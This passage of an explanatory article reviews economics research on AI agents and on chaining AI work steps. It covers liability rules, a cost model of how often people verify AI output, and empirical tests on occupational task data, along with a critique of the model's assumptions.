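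If an agent books a nonrefundable trip for the wrong month, liability rules determine who pays. Under negligence rules, it could be a person who relied on the AI carelessly. Under strict liability, it would be the firm that developed or deployed the agent, even if the firm had taken reasonable care. Shahidi and colleagues want to protect users without discouraging innovation, but they do not choose between these rules. They describe the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which covers software and its later updates, as the most advanced attempt so far.

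They also leave open whether agents would make people better off overall, writing that the net welfare effects "remain an empirical question." Agents could make markets more efficient, or they could mostly shift money from one group to another. To find out which, researchers will have to measure both sides of a market. Wiles and Horton's AI tool, for example, would have seemed a success if they had looked only at the time employers saved.

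## How firms hand runs of work to AI

While the Coasean chapter covers agents that deal with other people and firms, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* covers work inside a single firm. It focuses on how often a person has to stop and check what AI has done. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, an MIT Sloan article, Burnham quotes Shahidi on the aim: "We're trying to understand AI's effect at a broader system level."

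### Steps and chains

Demirer and colleagues treat production as a fixed sequence of steps, the smallest units of work. A person can do a step by hand. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person verifies the output. In an automated step, AI does the work and continues to the next step without a person checking the output.

An AI chain is a series of steps that AI performs in a row, with a person checking only the final output. The last step is therefore augmented, and any earlier steps are automated. A single augmented step counts as a chain of length one.

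The February 2026 version of the paper gives the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps as a chain. The data scientist would then check the report, but not the data or the analysis behind it.

AI has some probability of success at each step. If it fails at any of them the whole chain fails, and the worker tries again until it works. The expected cost, in the worker's time, is:

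expected cost = time to verify the last output once ÷ product of the success probabilities of all steps in the chain

Verification time includes the time spent writing the prompt. Adding a step to a chain doesn't add another check, but it lowers the chance of success, so the expected number of attempts rises. Demirer and colleagues assume that running the AI costs nothing, since firms often pay for it by subscription.

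Their main example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one AI attempt and check | AI success rate | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | By hand, 25 |
| **Second** | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | By hand, 6 |
| **Third** | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | With AI, 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.4 |

If each step goes separately to the worker or the AI, whichever takes less time, the total is 35.4 units of time. If the AI does all three steps as a chain, the total is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The AI gets all three right only about one time in four, so the worker can expect to check about four outputs. But each check takes 4 units, and nobody spends 25 units on the first step.

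AI does the second step here because it lies between the expensive first step and the cheap final check. Economists would normally expect a person to keep that step, because the person has the comparative advantage and can do it for less than AI, which would cost 3.5 ÷ 0.3, or 11.7. Chaining only the second and third steps would cost 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately.

Shahidi told Burnham that one task that is "super hard for the AI" can undermine a whole chain. In this example, the success rate would have to fall from 30% to about 12% before separate steps became cheaper than any chain.

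### What the formula assumes

Much of the saving depends on the assumption that a 4-unit check of the last output is enough to tell whether the first step worked, even though checking that step by itself takes 25 units, as long as doing it. This is plausible for a computer program that crashes if any part is wrong, but less so for the data scientist's report, which may read well even if the AI used sales figures from the wrong year. To notice the mistake, the data scientist might have to go back to the data.

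Demirer and colleagues answer part of this objection in a footnote. They write that checking a longer chain could take more time, for instance because each step adds a fixed overhead. Chaining would still save time as long as the overhead for an added step is less than the time it takes to do that step on its own.

This is reasonable if the worker incurs the overhead once, but a worker who incurs it on every attempt would do so about four times in the example. Suppose the overhead is 3 units per step, less than the cost of any of the three steps alone. The three-step chain would then cost 50.7, and doing the steps separately would be cheapest, at 38.8. Overhead can therefore eliminate the saving from chaining more easily than the footnote suggests, especially when the AI often fails.

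The formula also assumes that steps fail independently. If one misunderstanding makes several steps fail together, the chain succeeds more often than the product of the steps' success probabilities implies, so the formula overstates the chain's cost.

Failures that persist from one attempt to the next have the opposite effect. Suppose the AI succeeds 90% of the time with half of a firm's files and 10% of the time with the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives an average of two attempts per file. The true average is about 5.6, because the worker keeps retrying the difficult files. A sensible worker would give up on those and do them by hand, but the formula doesn't include that option.

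### Why order matters

AI saves more time when the steps it does well are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes 8 units of time by hand, or 6 to check if AI does it, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. Using AI for one easy step alone would take 8.6 units, so a person does it. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the four steps take 28 units. If the two easy steps are adjacent, AI can do both in 12.2 units instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2.

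The February version compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can give AI the background research, slides and examples as one block before class. A tutor does similar work between exchanges with a student, so has less to hand over at once.

Demirer and colleagues define a fragmentation index to measure how scattered such steps are. The index is the expected cost for an imaginary firm that knows which steps AI would get right at the first attempt. The firm chains each unbroken run of those steps unless doing the run by hand is cheaper. They prove that the index is between 0.25 and 1.25 times the lowest possible cost if every check takes one unit of time and every step takes at least that long by hand. This range is wide, so the index is only a rough guide to that cost.

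A firm can also find the cheapest arrangement exactly. It goes through the steps in order and records the cheapest way to complete the work up to each one, considering every chain that could end there. The number of calculations grows with the square of the number of steps, which is manageable even for long workflows.

### Why gains come in jumps

How much a firm gains from better AI depends on whether the improvement changes what the firm does. In an example with two steps, AI quality ranges from 0 to 1. The AI's probability of success is equal to its quality on the easy step and to its quality raised to the 11th power on the hard step.

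- **Below 0.50,** the firm uses no AI, and both steps together cost 14.
- **Between 0.50 and about 0.92,** AI does only the easy step, and the cost gradually falls to 10.3.
- **Above about 0.92,** AI does both steps as a chain, and the cost falls to 4 as quality approaches 1.

A small improvement in quality saves nearly 30 times as much just above the second threshold as just below it. The size of that jump depends on the invented numbers, but Demirer and colleagues prove more generally that returns to quality shrink between thresholds, and that at a threshold they never fall and usually jump.

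They compare this with the productivity J-curve. Steam engines, electricity and computers brought modest gains at first and much larger ones after firms reorganized production around them. Shahidi told Burnham that before the threshold "the costs of adopting AI dominate the gains." The model contains no such losses, because its firms use AI only where it saves time. Any losses would have to come from expenses the model leaves out, such as training staff.

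Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, even when machines improve smoothly. They assume that the qualities of all tasks multiply, and that a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the manual tasks, so automating one task leaves more time for the others. In the chaining paper, a shared check connects the steps instead, so it matters which steps are next to each other. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They also conclude that the usual exposure scores overstate how many workers AI would displace.

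### Where one job ends and another begins

In the long run, a firm can also change which steps belong to which job. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage is proportional to the total skill the job requires, and that the firm pays it for the whole time the job takes. The cost of a job is therefore its total skill multiplied by its total time. A professor earns a professor's wage even while wiping the board. A cleaner would be cheaper, but finding and instructing one mid-lecture would take the professor longer than wiping the board.

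In an example with three tasks, using three specialists is cheapest if handing over work takes no time, at a total cost of 9. Once hand-offs take time, the specialists cost 18.5. Having one worker do the first two tasks and another do the third is then slightly cheaper, at 18. One worker doing everything would cost 30.

AI could make jobs broader or narrower. If a worker only has to check AI's work on a task, the job may require less skill and time, so it costs less to combine that task with others. But hand-offs also become cheaper when the worker making them earns less, and AI can shorten them by summarizing what has been done. Cheaper hand-offs favor narrower jobs. The model does not predict which effect will be larger, and Demirer and colleagues do not test this part of the model, because firms have not had enough time to reorganize.

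Checking may also require a different kind of skill. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft of the paper, gives the example of Rick Rubin, a successful music producer who says he has no technical ability. He says artists pay for his confidence in his own taste.

Shahidi advises firms to redesign their workflows to be more AI-friendly. The model covers only part of that advice, because firms in it can choose their chains and jobs but can't change the steps or their order.

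### Data on real work

Demirer and colleagues test the short-run part of the model on two collections of work sequences. The first comes from O\*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. It covers 872 occupations and about 18,000 tasks but does not give the order of the tasks, so they asked GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to arrange each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable sequence.

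The second collection, from the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), has 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes. APQC's working groups record the steps in the order people perform them. One of the 525 groups starts with initiating a product recall, then lists assessing the hazard and informing people, and ends with closing the recall.

The authors also used APQC's lists to test GPT-5-mini. It put 70% of neighboring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance, and reproduced the whole sequence in 24% of cases. In a separate test on business travel records, it put "Request Payment" first, although that was the second-to-last step. The O\*NET sequences are therefore informative but contain many errors.

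Each task is also labeled by whether it is AI-exposed and whether it is AI-executed. The exposure labels come from earlier research by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in which human raters judged whether a language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time a task takes. The execution labels come from the 2025 Anthropic Economic Index, which matched millions of conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. By these measures, 44% of O\*NET tasks are AI-exposed and 13% are AI-executed.

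APQC's steps have no such labels, so the authors matched each step to the O\*NET task with the most similar description and copied that task's labels if the match was close enough. Only 15% of steps had a close enough match. The authors counted the rest as neither exposed nor executed, which leaves 12% of APQC steps exposed and 4% executed.

The usage labels cover only Claude, and they are old for a technology that changes this quickly, so chains may have become longer since 2025. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) also warn in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities found in many occupations. They find that in most occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of workers use it. A task labeled AI-executed may therefore be one that most workers still do without AI.

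The labels also do not show whether anyone checked one task before AI began the next. Demirer and colleagues count any run of neighboring AI-executed tasks as a chain, even if different people did them and checked every output. Their tests can show whether AI use clusters, but not whether workers skip checks.

### Three tests

The first prediction is that AI-executed steps come in runs. The average run in O\*NET is 1.45 steps, longer than in nearly all of 1,000 shuffles of the tasks within each occupation. In APQC it is 1.16, compared with an average of 1.09 after shuffling.

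Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, but the runs are short. They average 1.45 steps, so more than half contain only one. In APQC, neighboring steps with similar descriptions may also have received their labels from the same O\*NET task, which alone would create some runs.

The second prediction is that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the steps next to it. To test this, the authors compare similar tasks in different occupations. For example, both anthropologists and forensic technicians document things with photographs or video, but the labels show AI use only for the anthropologists' task.

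A task is about 11 percentage points more likely to be AI-executed when the task just before or after it is AI-executed. The difference falls to between 4 and 6 points with fixed effects that compare tasks within the same group of occupations or the same type of activity. Tasks two places away matter much less, which fits the model, since most runs are too short to reach them.

This is the best evidence for chaining in O\*NET, but it is an association, because no one randomly varied how firms arranged their work or how much of it they gave to AI. GPT-5-mini may also have placed tasks on similar topics together, and people may use Claude for such tasks without chaining them. The authors could not repeat the test in APQC, where too few similar steps had different outcomes.

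The third prediction is that AI does less of the work when exposed steps are scattered. Scatter is measured as the number of units divided by the number of steps, where each unbroken run of exposed steps is one unit and each remaining step is also one unit. A five-step workflow with two exposed steps scores 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, if those two steps are adjacent, and 1 if they are apart.

In O\*NET, fragmentation has no detectable effect after accounting for the share of exposed steps. The coefficients range from -0.01 to -0.09, and none is statistically significant. In APQC they range from -0.26 to -0.35, and all are significant. A coefficient of -0.35 means that when fragmentation is one standard deviation higher, the AI-executed share is 0.35 standard deviations lower.

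Demirer and colleagues think the effect appears in APQC because people recorded the order there, rather than a language model guessing it. That is plausible, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how similar two descriptions must be before a step receives a task's labels. They set the cutoff at 0.71, but the coefficient is -0.63 at 0.69 and -0.11 at 0.72. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the coefficient is negative at all 11 cutoffs they tried.

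In earlier versions, Demirer and colleagues made a stronger claim from O\*NET alone. Their November 2025 draft reported that occupations with more scattered steps had substantially less AI execution. They were using the present title by January 22, 2026, and in the February 22 version they reported coefficients of -0.23, -0.21 and -0.14, all highly significant. Those estimates used a broad definition of exposure. With a narrower one, they found no clear effect even in that version.

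In the current version, which uses the broad definition, the effect in O\*NET is no longer significant. Demirer and colleagues still write in their NBER abstract that AI execution is more common where exposed steps cluster, without mentioning that only the APQC data support this.
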